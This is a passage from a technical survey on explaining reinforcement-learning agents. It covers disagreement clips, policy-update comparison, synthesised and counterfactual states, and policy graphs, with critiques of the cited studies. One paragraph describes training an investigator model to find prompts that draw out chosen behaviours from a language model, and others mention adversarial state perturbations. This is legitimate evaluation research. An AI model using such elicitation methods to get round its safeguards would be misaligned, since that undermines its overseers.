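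School pupils sometimes learn more from correcting a wrong solution than from solving a problem from scratch. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested whether this also helps people learn a robot's policy. All 39 participants watched the same clips and took tests on the same maps. One group only predicted the robot's route, another also explained its prediction, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes came from the most common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data.

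The three groups did not differ significantly in the immediate test or in a second test one day later. On average, the two groups that gave explanations got more routes right in the second test than in the first, while the other group got fewer. This difference was not significant either, and only 30 people returned. Narayan estimates that a proper study would need 20 to 40 people per group instead of 12 to 14. For now, there is no good evidence that wrong examples help people learn a policy.

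Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and only two mainly copied earlier clips. These 15 also predicted better than most of the others. This fits the results from the coloured grid, but the lesson was built around rewards and may have encouraged people to reason that way.

### Finding where two agents disagree

Someone choosing between two agents could watch a separate summary of each, but if the agents act alike in high-stakes moments, the summaries may look the same. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, look for the differences directly. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, works as follows:

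1. Run one agent, the leader, and at every state ask the other agent which action it would take.
2. When the two choose differently, save the state. Let the second agent take over for a few steps (5 in one experiment, 10 in the other) and record where it goes.
3. Return to the saved state and continue with the leader until the next disagreement.
4. After ten games, swap the agents' roles and repeat, because the leader determines which states come up.
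5. Score each disagreement by how different the two outcomes are, and keep the top five for each leader. Skip clips that overlap heavily or in which the agents end up back together.
6. Show both continuations on the same screen, with a coloured box around each agent.

In the ghost game, the careful and careless agents differ only when the ghost is in the doorway, so every clip would show that scene. Comparing the careful agent with one that differed from it only in the lower lane would produce no clips, because neither agent goes there.

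The score compares the last states of the two continuations, s₁ and s₂:

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

V(s) is the sum of both agents' value estimates for s, with each agent's Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Amitai and Amir look at the outcome because two agents can disagree strongly about a choice that hardly matters, such as which side to overtake on.

This leaves out reward earned along the way. If both continuations in the ghost game run to the end, one finishes at the goal and the other at the ghost. Neither final state has any future reward, so the score is zero even though the decision is worth 36 points. An analyst can avoid this by adding the reward earned on each continuation, rescaled the same way as the values.

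### How well disagreement clips worked

Amitai and Amir compared their summaries with a version of HIGHLIGHTS that scores states by the gap between the best and second-best actions. In the first study, 74 people chose the better of two Frogger players. The best player averaged 110,000 points and the others 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw disagreements were significantly more successful on all three pairs. Some people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries were put off the best player because it looked indecisive, probably due to a single clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs.

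The comparison was somewhat uneven. The HIGHLIGHTS group saw one five-clip video of each agent. The other group saw two five-clip videos with both agents in each, so it saw twice as many clips of each agent.

In the second study, 45 people watched cars on a motorway and judged which of two had more of some trait, such as keeping its distance. People did significantly better with disagreement clips for one pair of cars, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. The other pair showed no significant difference, and people had no clear preference between the two kinds of summary. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) also found no inherent preference for contrastive explanations. People generally preferred a complete explanation of a policy when it was no longer than the contrastive one.

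Disagreement clips don't show how often two agents differ. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) measures this by drawing fresh states from both agents' runs and calculating the share in which the agents choose the same action. When half the states come from each agent, the careful and careless agents agree on about 92% of them, even though one scores far better. A buyer should see both the agreement rate and the clips, since either alone could mislead.

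### Differences of preference and differences of skill

Two cars may drive equally well but disagree about whether to merge in front of a lorry or behind it. DISAGREEMENTS can miss this difference. Suppose a cautious car's value estimates are 0.9 for ending up behind the lorry and 0.5 for ending up in front, and a hurried car's are the reverse. The two cars' estimates add up to 1.4 for either outcome, so the disagreement scores zero, even though it may be what a buyer wants to know. This may partly explain why the method had less of an advantage on the motorway, where the cars differed in their rewards, than in Frogger.

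Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for such cases. They collect disagreements in the same way and attribute one to preference if it meets three conditions:

- Both agents are confident in their choice. The measure converts each agent's Q-values to probabilities in proportion to e^Q and averages the two highest probabilities, and the result must be above 0.8.
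- The agents' value estimates for the state where they disagree are within 0.1 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Ten steps later, each agent's estimate for its own outcome is within 0.1 of the other's.

The last condition filters out differences of skill, because a weaker agent will usually end up somewhere that it rates as worse.

They tested this on a car that has to merge into a lane with another car in it. The baseline car was cautious and merged behind. They compared it with cars that had a larger and larger reward for making progress:

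| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious car | Due to preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The car with a weight of 1 also merged behind, while the other three merged in front, so the counts match the behaviour. The method found no preference differences between cars with identical rewards, or between a trained car and a barely trained one, although each pair disagreed roughly 2,000 to 3,000 times. Even near-identical agents disagree often, so a raw count of disagreements is a poor measure of how different two agents are.

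The confidence condition depends on the scale of the Q-values. With five actions and Q-values between 0 and 1, the highest possible probability is about 0.40, so no disagreement could pass the 0.8 threshold. With unscaled values, multiplying every reward by ten makes an agent look more confident without changing what it does. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on thresholds they set by hand.

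### Showing what an update changed

The two agents may also be an old and a new version of the same one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied people who correct an agent and then have to decide whether the resulting update is an improvement. The agent collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, a participant watched it play and corrected its actions. The program then proposed the policy that best matched the corrections so far, from a set trained in advance. There were four ways of presenting the update, each to a different group:

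- a message that the agent had changed, with no demonstration and no choice about accepting it;
- both versions side by side on the board that the participant had just corrected;
- both versions on a random board;
- both versions on the board where their scores differed most.

The researchers checked whether participants chose the version that scored better on the corrected board and whether they chose the one that scored better on average over 18 boards. At the end, participants decided whether they or the agent should play a round for a cash bonus. The analysis included 280 participants.

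People who saw the corrected board were best at judging which version did better on that board, but people who saw the board with the largest difference were best at judging which did better overall. The gap was widest for harmful updates, where people who saw the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the corrected board. Those who saw the largest difference also finished with better agents than the groups that saw a random board or no demonstration.

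Solomon and colleagues attribute the 42% to a tendency to assume that feedback always improves an agent, even though the instructions warned that updates could make it worse. This is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate that tendency. The group without demonstrations had no choice to make, so the study didn't measure what people assume before they see anything. In that group, 74% of updates helped on the corrected board and only 65% helped on average. Some updates therefore improved play on the corrected board while making it worse elsewhere, and a person who accepted one after watching that board may have been relying on the improvement they saw.

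Finding the board with the largest difference requires a score that reflects what the user wants. The experiment had such a score because the researchers set the rewards and told participants what they were. In practice, people often correct an agent because nobody has managed to write down the right reward. A single extreme board can also mislead, for instance if the new version is slightly better on 17 boards and much worse on the 18th.

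Solomon and colleagues suggest combining the corrected board, which shows people the effect of their feedback, with the high-contrast board. A line of text giving the number of boards on which the new version scored higher would help viewers judge how typical the two examples are.

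## Synthesising states in which the agent favours a given action

The clips in the previous sections all come from runs of the agent. Someone who supervises a driving agent may instead want to start from an action and ask when the car would brake hard. An analyst who saved the Q-values can sort the recorded states by how strongly the agent favours braking and look at the top few dozen. But this finds only situations that came up during the recording. If no pedestrian ran into the road, the sorted list can't show whether the agent would brake for one.

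An analyst can instead synthesise states. They train a generative model, which learns from examples to produce similar data, and adjust its output until the agent favours the chosen action.

### Why starting from noise fails

An agent's network is differentiable, so we can compute how a small change to each pixel of an image would affect the value the agent assigns to an action such as braking. An obvious way to synthesise a state in which the agent favours braking is to start with random pixels and repeatedly adjust them to raise that value. With some added constraints, this method can produce recognisable pictures for an image classifier, but for game-playing agents it tends to produce coloured noise to which the agent assigns a very high value.

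Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried optimising images for an Atari agent, with the usual remedies of smoothing, blurring, and randomly shifting, rotating and cropping the image. None of these produced anything resembling a game frame. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) describes the same problem with an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game. Images optimised to excite particular neurons were "featureless clouds of color", even after the researchers retrained the agent on more varied graphics.

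The researchers' explanation is that the agent can play well using visual shortcuts, such as a small arrangement of pixels that always marks a coin. These shortcuts work on game frames, but almost no possible images are game frames, and training doesn't determine how the network responds to other images. When the researchers instead selected the recorded frames that most strongly activated parts of the network, they found recognisable objects such as coins and buzzsaws. A search for new states therefore has to stay close to real ones.

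### Learning what real states look like

Rupprecht and colleagues use a variational autoencoder (VAE) to keep the search close to real states. One network, the encoder, compresses a frame into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and another, the decoder, turns a code back into a frame. In their Atari experiments, a colour frame contains 21,168 numbers and its code contains 100.

They recorded 10,000 frames while the agent played with one random action in ten. Training the VAE on these took about four hours on one graphics card. It minimises a loss with three parts:

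L = L_p + 10⁻³ L_a + 10⁻⁴ L_KL

- L_p is the reconstruction error. It squares the difference between each pixel and its reconstruction and multiplies the result by the pixel's saliency, a measure of how much the agent's output would change if that pixel changed. An ordinary VAE tends to lose small objects. The ball in Pong covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly adds to an unweighted error, but the agent can't play without it.
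- L_a is the squared difference between the agent's outputs for the original frame and for the reconstruction. For an agent that uses Q-values, these outputs are the Q-values.
- L_KL measures how far the codes are from a standard normal distribution. The encoder gives a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each dimension of the code, and L_KL = ½ Σ(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²), which is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. This part of the loss packs the codes of real frames together, so a random code drawn from the same distribution should decode to a plausible frame.

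This training doesn't change the agent, but the analyst needs access to its network because the losses use the network's gradients as well as the agent's choices.

### Searching for a chosen response

Once the generator is ready, the search works as follows:

1. Draw a random latent code x.
2. Decode it into a frame, give the frame to the agent, and read off its Q-values q.
3. Calculate the energy E(x) = T(q) + αR(x). The target function T is low when the agent responds as the analyst wants. The regulariser R is the same measure of distance from a standard normal distribution as in training.
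4. Work out how E depends on each number in the code, and move the code a small step in the direction that lowers E.
5. Repeat until E stops falling, then decode the final code and look at the frame.

A large α gives more ordinary frames, while a small α allows stranger frames that get a stronger response.

Some targets involve the highest or lowest Q-value, for which Rupprecht and colleagues use smooth approximations:

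M(q) = Σ qᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ)

m(q) = −M(−q)

M is a weighted average of the Q-values in which high values count most. The larger β is, the closer M comes to the true maximum and m to the true minimum. The main targets are then:

| Situation wanted | T, to be minimised |
|---|---|
| Action a has a high value | −Q(s, a) |
| Even the best action has a low value | M(q) |
| Even the worst action has a high value | −m(q) |
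| The best action is far better than the worst | m(q) − M(q) |

The second target produces states that the agent rates as hopeless, and the third produces states it rates as safe. The fourth produces states of high importance, even if none appear in a recording.

The paper's printed formulas for the last two targets are the negatives of those above. They suit a search that maximises T, but the paper describes one that minimises the energy, so their signs need to be flipped when implementing the method. In the ghost game with β = 1, for example, the Q-values in front of the ghost are −21 and 15, so m(q) − M(q) is −36. On the open path, where the gap is one point, it is about −0.5. Minimising this target therefore leads to the state in front of the ghost, while minimising the printed version leads to the open path, where the choice of action hardly matters. Two further targets in the paper,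 based on the sum of the Q-values, need the same correction.

The first target has a different problem. A state in which an action has a high value isn't necessarily one in which the agent would choose it. In the ghost game, waiting has its highest value, 18 points, on square 9, because the finish is only one step away. The agent never waits there, since stepping forward is worth 19. To find states in which the agent favours action a, it is better to minimise

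(highest Q-value among the other actions) − Q(s, a)

For waiting, this is 1 on square 9 and −36 in front of the ghost. If the agent has action probabilities instead of Q-values, the analyst can minimise −ln π(a|s).

### Flaws found in two agents

Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames for 50 Atari games. The most useful ones came from Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots enemies and has to surface for air before its supply runs out. For each action, they searched for states in which that action had a high value. Many of the frames for every action showed the submarine with little air left, when moving up is the only sensible choice. They suspected that the agent had never learned to surface, so they ran it several times and found that it mostly died by suffocation.

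The runs were needed to establish this, because a high value for moving left in the frames doesn't mean that the agent would move left, as the example of square 9 shows. An analyst could also have found the flaw by tallying how the recorded games ended. Rupprecht and colleagues accept that it could be found in the 10,000 training frames, but argue that looking at a handful of synthesised ones is much easier.

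They also built a driving simulator and trained an agent to drive fast while avoiding pedestrians. When they searched for states in which it would brake, most of the frames contained cars or people, but one showed an empty road. They took this as a sign that the agent sometimes brakes for no reason.

Rupprecht and colleagues trained a driving agent among pedestrians who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming, then searched for states in which it expected a low return. The 16 samples they show contain other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but nobody about to be hit. They inferred that the agent had not learned how serious it is to hit a person. When they tested it among pedestrians who stepped into the road while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

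This inference was riskier than the one about Seaquest because it relied on something missing from the samples. The generator had presumably learned from the same careful pedestrians, so it may have been unable to generate a person in front of the car, however low the agent would have rated that scene. The test drive again settled the question. A quicker check would be to give the agent a simulator frame with a person in its path and read its value estimate.

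### How well agents play from generated frames

If the generator leaves out or distorts something the agent relies on, the agent's response to a synthesised frame says little about how it would respond to the real situation. To test for this, Rupprecht and colleagues had agents play whole games from reconstructions. At each step, they passed the real frame through the encoder and decoder and gave the agent the result. A perfect generator would leave the score unchanged. These are the average scores over 20 runs:

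| What the agent sees | Pong | Q*bert | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 64 | 108 |
| Reconstructions, ordinary VAE | −8 | 26 | 95 |
| Reconstructions, saliency weighting only | 4 | 28 | 98 |
| Reconstructions, full method | 14 | 31 | 109 |

In Pong, an agent that normally wins lost when it played from the ordinary VAE's reconstructions, but the full method restored its full score. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its cubes, the agent kept less than half its score even with the full method. The reconstructions omit or distort something the agent relies on. Synthesised Q*bert frames come from the same decoder and probably share the defect, so the agent may seem to favour jumping left in a frame only because of an error in the frame.

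The drop in score may overstate how often this happens, since one misread frame can make the agent lose a life and all the points it would have scored afterwards. A more direct measure is how often the agent chooses the same action for a real frame and its reconstruction. Even perfect agreement would not guarantee good synthesised states, because the search can reach codes that no real frame produces.

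### Whether the states are new

A generator could also pass these tests by memorising its training frames, but it would then add nothing to the recording. Rupprecht and colleagues compared synthesised frames with their closest training frames, counting a pixel as different if its colour differed by at least 25%. On average, a quarter of the pixels differed. More than 20% of pixels differed in 73% of samples, and more than 30% differed in 16% of samples.

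So the generator wasn't copying. But blur or a slight shift in the scenery can change many pixels without creating a new situation. The comparison also has no baseline. If a fresh frame from the simulator also differs from its nearest training frame in a quarter of its pixels, the synthesised frames are no more novel than newly recorded ones. An example from Seaquest is more persuasive, because the training frame with the closest target score showed the submarine in a similar predicament but with the enemies in different places.

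### What can go wrong with a synthesised state

A decoder learns how frames look but not the rules of the game, so after training on the ghost game it might draw the ghost in the lower lane, where it never appears. Other synthesised states are legal but unreachable under this policy, or reachable only through a long and unlikely series of moves. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) covers methods that address this by counting the actions between an altered state and the original. This requires a simulator or a record of which states follow which.

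The search can also turn up mistakes, because it looks for extreme responses and some of the most extreme will come from frames that the generator has drawn badly or the agent has misjudged. The agent can misjudge even realistic frames. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), realistic alterations to what agents saw cut their rewards by more than half. The analyst may want to find the agent's mistakes, but only those that could happen in use.

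*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in searching for driving scenarios that make a car fail. A search guided only by bad outcomes may exploit loopholes in the simulator or settle on one narrow family of failures. It can also hide the cause, since one collision may come from noticing a car too late and an identical one from unstable steering. *SPHINX* first diagnoses weaknesses from what the policy attends to and how uncertain and erratic its controls are, then builds scenarios to match.

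Synthesised states, like runs from unusual starting states, don't show how often anything happens in normal play. If 40 of 50 synthesised Seaquest frames show an empty air tank, that reflects the search objective, not how often the agent's tank is empty.

These problems suggest a routine for checking a pattern before reporting it:

1. Test the generator on recorded frames that it did not train on. If the agent often chooses a different action for the reconstruction, improve the generator before going further.
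2. Run the search from about 50 random codes and look at all the results, not just the striking ones. Decode another 50 random codes without any search. An empty air tank is informative only if it is clearly more common in the first set.
3. For each pattern that recurs, find the most similar recorded states and see whether the agent acts the same way in them. Measure similarity by features that matter in the task, such as the air level and the distance to the nearest enemy, because the background dominates a comparison of pixels.
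4. Set up the situation in the simulator, or steer the agent towards it, and let the agent continue from there. Do the same for similar situations without the suspicious feature.
5. Count how often the situation comes up in the ordinary runs, and give that figure with the picture.

A pattern with no recorded counterpart in step 3 may still be real, since the method is meant to find unrecorded situations. But it remains a hypothesis until the agent has acted in such a situation.

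### Altering a real state until the action changes

A viewer shown an entirely new scene may not be able to tell which part of it the agent is responding to. A counterfactual state makes this clearer. If the agent takes action a in a real state s, the counterfactual is s changed as little as possible so that the agent takes a different action a′. In the ghost game, removing the ghost from the doorway makes the agent step forward instead of waiting.

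Researchers also use "counterfactual" for comparisons that change the agent's actions but keep the same starting state. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's run with one in which it acts differently. Similarly, *Look Back* (2026) uses a generative model to simulate how Chrome's dinosaur game would have continued after another action, and trains agents on the results.

The simplest way to make a counterfactual state is to edit the frame by hand. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) includes a frame from the racing game Enduro in which the agent steers right while accelerating. When the cars on its left are removed, the agent steers left. Editing by hand works well when the analyst already suspects which object matters, but a generator can suggest changes the analyst hasn't thought of.

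*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first generator of this kind for agents, according to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. The generator redraws a frame from a code for the scene and the agent's action probabilities. During training, a second network learns to predict the probabilities from the code, while the encoder that produces the code learns to make this prediction fail. The code therefore loses whatever influences the agent's choice, and the generator has to get that information from the probabilities. Changing the probabilities then changes only the parts of the picture connected with the choice of action.

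Simply setting the probability of a′ to 1 could give unrealistic pictures, because the agent may never be that certain. Olson and colleagues instead start from z₀, a compressed version of the agent's internal representation of the frame, and look for a nearby z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + ln(1 − π(a′|z))

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. The generator then produces the new frame using the action probabilities at z.

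### Whether altered states help people

Olson and colleagues first asked 30 people to rate frames from the game Space Invaders from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down generator 1.93. Some generated frames had obvious faults. Small objects such as shots occasionally vanished, and a generated Seaquest frame contained two submarines, a combination absent from the training data.

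In a second study, 60 people tried to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well. Participants watched each agent play a game, then looked at ten states per agent, each paired with a counterfactual state in which the agent would act differently. Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals. The others saw real frames, found by searching 25 million recorded frames for the most similar state with a different action.

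| Paired with | Correct after the videos | Correct after the pairs | Named the exact flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Recorded frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The drop in the second row is not statistically significant, but the recorded frames did not help the way the generated ones did. Even among 25 million frames, the closest match often differed in irrelevant ways, such as having many more aliens. This makes recorded neighbours poor for isolating what an agent responds to, though they are still useful for checking how it behaves.

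For the flawed agent's pictures, Olson and colleagues used twice the usual value of the setting that controls how much a picture changes, to make the changes easy to see. Some people may have spotted the flawed agent because its pictures looked different, but that would not easily explain how 18 of the 30 worked out what the agent couldn't see.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the altered frames change the agent's action. For the same two Space Invaders agents, frames from the earlier method produced the intended action only 18% and 17% of the time, about as often as a random choice among the game's six actions would match it. People in the earlier study had therefore diagnosed the flaw from frames that mostly failed to produce the intended action. Huber and colleagues think the frames helped because the generator leaves irrelevant objects unchanged.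 The ship never moved in the flawed agent's frames, which suggested that the agent was ignoring it.

Their own method sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose and trains a generator to translate frames from one group to another, much as image-translation programs turn horses into zebras. It needs only frames and actions, with no access to the agent's network. The generator G learns to satisfy three demands:

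- A second network should be unable to tell its frames from real ones.
- That network, which also learns to predict the agent's choices, should predict a′ for the new frame.
- Translating the new frame back should restore the original, which means keeping ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁ small.

The resulting frames produced the intended action 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for the earlier method. When preparing the data, Huber and colleagues left out frames in which the agent had acted at random, removed duplicates and balanced the number of frames per action. Without these steps, the success rate for one Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%. The test itself may have caused some of the remaining failures. The agents normally see four successive frames, but the test gave them one generated frame repeated four times, so nothing appeared to move.

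Huber and colleagues then tested whether the frames help people understand what an agent is trying to do. They used three Pac-Man agents: one trained with the normal rewards, one rewarded only for power pills, and one rewarded only for staying alive. Each participant saw five states per agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and picked the objects they thought mattered most to that agent. People who saw only the states got 0.80 of the three agents right on average. Those who also saw counterfactuals from the earlier method got 1.18 right, and those who saw the new ones got 1.65.

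The gain from the new counterfactuals was significant, but the groups may not have been fully comparable. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people recruited to see the new counterfactuals and none of those who saw only the states. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual, which could apply only to people who were given them, so the remaining 23 may have been more attentive.

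Understanding the agents better didn't help people choose the right one for scoring points or for surviving. Huber and colleagues note that choosing correctly also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score a lot by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. People were no more satisfied with the counterfactuals than with the plain states, and some complained about visual faults.

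Since the new method takes about a hundredth of a second per frame, an analyst can generate many frames and show only those that change the agent's action. Someone should still check these frames because, as Olson and colleagues warn, an agent may assign a high probability to an action in an image that any player would recognise as fake, or after a change too small to see. *SAFE-RL* (2024) uses a saliency map to concentrate changes on the regions that affect the agent's decision, which reduces irrelevant changes. On a driving task and three Atari games, its counterfactuals were more plausible and informative than those of earlier methods.

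### Diffusion models and edited scenes

Blur and missing objects are partly a product of older generators. Many newer ones are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and build a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the analyst can adjust the image towards the response they want. *FiRe* (2026) describes diffusion as a major approach to counterfactual images for classifiers, where the classifier's gradients can guide these adjustments. A policy's gradients could in principle be used the same way. However, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* describes counterfactuals for agents as still confined to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. The driving task in *SAFE-RL* is an exception.

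In driving research, diffusion models mostly generate traffic situations in which a car fails, rather than ones in which it takes a particular action. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the worst cases found so far. In one of four scenarios, 21% of the diffusion model's samples ended in failure, compared with none of the cross-entropy method's. In another, both rates were below 1%. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses guided diffusion to make another car cut in and brake in front of the one under test. Both driving planners tested caused more collisions, and the one that did better in normal traffic deteriorated more, so comparing them only in normal traffic could easily lead someone to choose the wrong one for a busy road.

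Another approach is to describe the change in words. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used an image-editing model to add new objects to camera images of a robot's workspace or change the background. A video model then predicted what the robot's cameras would see as the policy acted. In the predicted videos, a robot told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl went for a familiar banana instead.

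The team also recreated the edited scenes with real objects and ran the robot in them, a check against real behaviour that most work on synthesised states lacks. For the strongest policy, predicted success rates under different kinds of change correlated with the real ones at 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions. The predictions ranked the changes well by difficulty but underestimated absolute success rates. Because a person chose each kind of change, the method won't find situations that nobody thought of.

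For a language model, the corresponding task is to find prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes a method that trains a second model to guess which prompt led to a given response, then refines it to prefer prompts that make the target response more likely, with extra rounds of training to keep the prompts varied. The results are easier to check than images, since the analyst can give each prompt to the original model and read the reply. However, the prompts may be unlike anything that users write, and finding them doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

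## Grouping states and drawing the policy as a graph

Clips and synthesised states show a policy one situation at a time. Someone who has seen the careful agent wait for the ghost and take the upper lane still has to work out which comes first and what usually follows. A policy graph shows this order. Each node is an abstract state, which is a group of similar states, and is labelled with the action the agent usually takes in them. Each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

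The groups contain individual states, whereas the clusters used earlier for picking clips mostly contained whole runs or parts of runs. A graph is also a simplified substitute for the policy, so it can be wrong in ways that a recording can't. Saulières counts nine graph methods among the 34 works that fit a readable substitute to an existing agent.

### A graph from forty transitions

Suppose the careful agent plays four episodes of the ghost game. It finds the doorway clear in two of them, waits one turn in another and waits three turns in the last. This makes 40 transitions. If we group the states into the four kinds used earlier, the probability on the arrow from group c to group c′ is

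P(c, c′) = (transitions from c to c′) / (all transitions that start in c)

| Group | Usual action | Transitions | Where they lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open path | Step forward | 28 | Open path 16 (57%), fork 4 (14%), finish 4 (14%), doorway clear 2 (7%), ghost in doorway 2 (7%) |
| Fork | Take upper lane | 4 | Open path 4 (100%) |
| Doorway clear | Step forward | 4 | Open path 4 (100%) |
| Ghost in doorway | Wait | 4 | Ghost in doorway 2 (50%), doorway clear 2 (50%) |

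The action labels are right for all 40 steps, but the arrows are misleading. The open-path group includes squares near both the start and the finish, so the graph has an arrow from this group, where the agent starts, straight to the finish. If we simulate runs by following the arrows at random according to their probabilities, half the runs finish without passing the doorway, which the real agent has to pass every time. Following the most likely arrow from each node also fails, because the simulated agent then stays on the open path forever.

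The simulation goes wrong because it assumes that the next group depends only on the current one. This Markov assumption holds for the game's original states but often fails once states are merged.

### Abstract Policy Graphs

A better grouping would separate the squares near the start from those near the finish. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, find such groups automatically. Their method builds an Abstract Policy Graph from a policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions. It begins with all states together and divides them as follows:

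1. Discard any transition in which the current policy would have acted differently. This makes it possible to reuse recordings from training.
2. Divide the remaining transitions by action.
3. Within each group, score every yes/no feature f by how strongly it is related to the state value: I_f = |q₁ − q₀| × √(p₁p₀). Here q₁ and q₀ are the average values of the states with and without the feature, and p₁ and p₀ are their shares of the group.
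4. Find the highest score in any group and split that group on that feature. Repeat until no score exceeds a threshold ε.
5. Count transitions between the final groups, as in the table above, with an extra node for the end of the episode.

The method uses state values because states with similar values often, but not always, lead to similar futures. In the ghost game, square 6 and square 7 with the ghost present are both worth 15 points, but the method puts them in different groups because it first divides states by action.

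Suppose the ghost game has three features: whether the agent is past the fork, whether it is past the doorway, and whether the ghost is present. Dividing by action separates waiting and the choice of lane from ordinary steps forward. Among the ordinary steps, "past the fork" scores 2.4, "past the doorway" 2.2 and "ghost present" 0.3. With ε = 1, the method splits on the fork, then on the doorway, and stops. This removes the false shortcut to the finish and leaves five groups: squares 1–2, the fork, squares 4–7 when the agent steps forward, states where the agent waits, and squares 8–9.

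The new graph still gives a one in three chance of meeting the ghost, but the true chance is one in two. This is because the group for squares 4–7 includes both an agent approaching the doorway and one that has just finished waiting. Giving square 7 its own group would fix this. In other tasks, no way of splitting states by the current observation is enough, because the agent's choice depends on something it learned earlier. *GraphACM* (2026), which merges repeated runs of language-model agents into a graph, therefore includes information from previous interactions in its abstract states.

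Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best actions. In the ghost game this gap is zero, because the two lanes are equally good, so the method would split on any feature that has an effect, however small. The square root in the score also makes rare features easy to miss. A feature that changes the value by 5 points but occurs in 1% of a group's states scores only 0.5. An analyst looking for rare dangers should also check the plain difference |q₁ − q₀|.

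Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated production task in which the agent makes items out of other items. With 15 items there are 32,768 states. Given transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states, the method correctly identified whether a feature mattered in more than 93% of cases. Its predictions of later actions were consistently right when the task had no randomness. When the task was random, they became gradually less accurate for actions further ahead. The number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items, even as the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion.

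These are favourable conditions, though. The tests of prediction and graph size used transitions covering half of all non-terminal states, a share nobody could record in a large game. The method also requires a deterministic policy and yes/no features.

### Why images need usable features first

When an agent's only input is the pixels on the screen, comparing states by their pixels can hide the difference between situations that call for opposite actions, such as meeting an edible or a deadly ghost in Pac-Man. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) gives another example from Seaquest, where a few pixels show whether the submarine has picked up a diver. The submarine refills its air if it surfaces with a diver but loses a life if it surfaces without one.

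In an early example of mapping a deep agent's behaviour, Zahavy and colleagues compared game states by the network's internal representation rather than by pixels. They recorded 120,000 game states from deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values from images, and saved the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for each state. They used t-SNE to place states with similar activations close together on a map. They then coloured the map by features they had extracted by hand, such as the oxygen level, and looked at what the states in each cluster had in common.

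The maps showed the agents' habits. In Breakout, the agent dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then kept the ball above the bricks. In Pac-Man, it collected the four bonus bricks in a particular order. The Seaquest agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies, and it never collected more than two divers.

Zahavy and colleagues also automated the grouping, using each state's position on the map and its estimated value. They took neighbouring steps into account so that a run wouldn't keep switching between groups. They found graphs with fewer than 15 groups too simple to be useful and graphs with more than 25 too cumbersome.

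Activations aren't labelled, so a person still has to look at the frames in each group and work out what they share. Mixing two situations in one group also makes a consistent agent seem to act at random, as grouping by square did in the ghost game. In an example from Zahavy and colleagues, an agent fetches a ball and returns by an overlapping route. Grouping by position alone mixes the two journeys, but also grouping by whether the agent has reached the ball separates them. This is a good reason to extract such features before building the graph for image tasks, either from the game's memory or with an object detector.

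### CAPS: groups with sentence labels

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, set out to make graphs that people without technical training could read. CAPS takes fewer than 500 recorded steps and clusters them by state, action and estimated value. Its clustering algorithm scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart, which isolates regions where real points are dense. Cutting the tree at different heights gives a series of graphs from coarse to detailed. CAPS picks the height that minimises

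(value error) + (average entropy of the actions in a group) + α × (number of groups)

The value error is the squared difference between a group's average value and the value implied by its outgoing arrows, averaged over the groups. The published formula for the implied value omits the reward earned on the step, so an implementer should add it. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the value error by 100 and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

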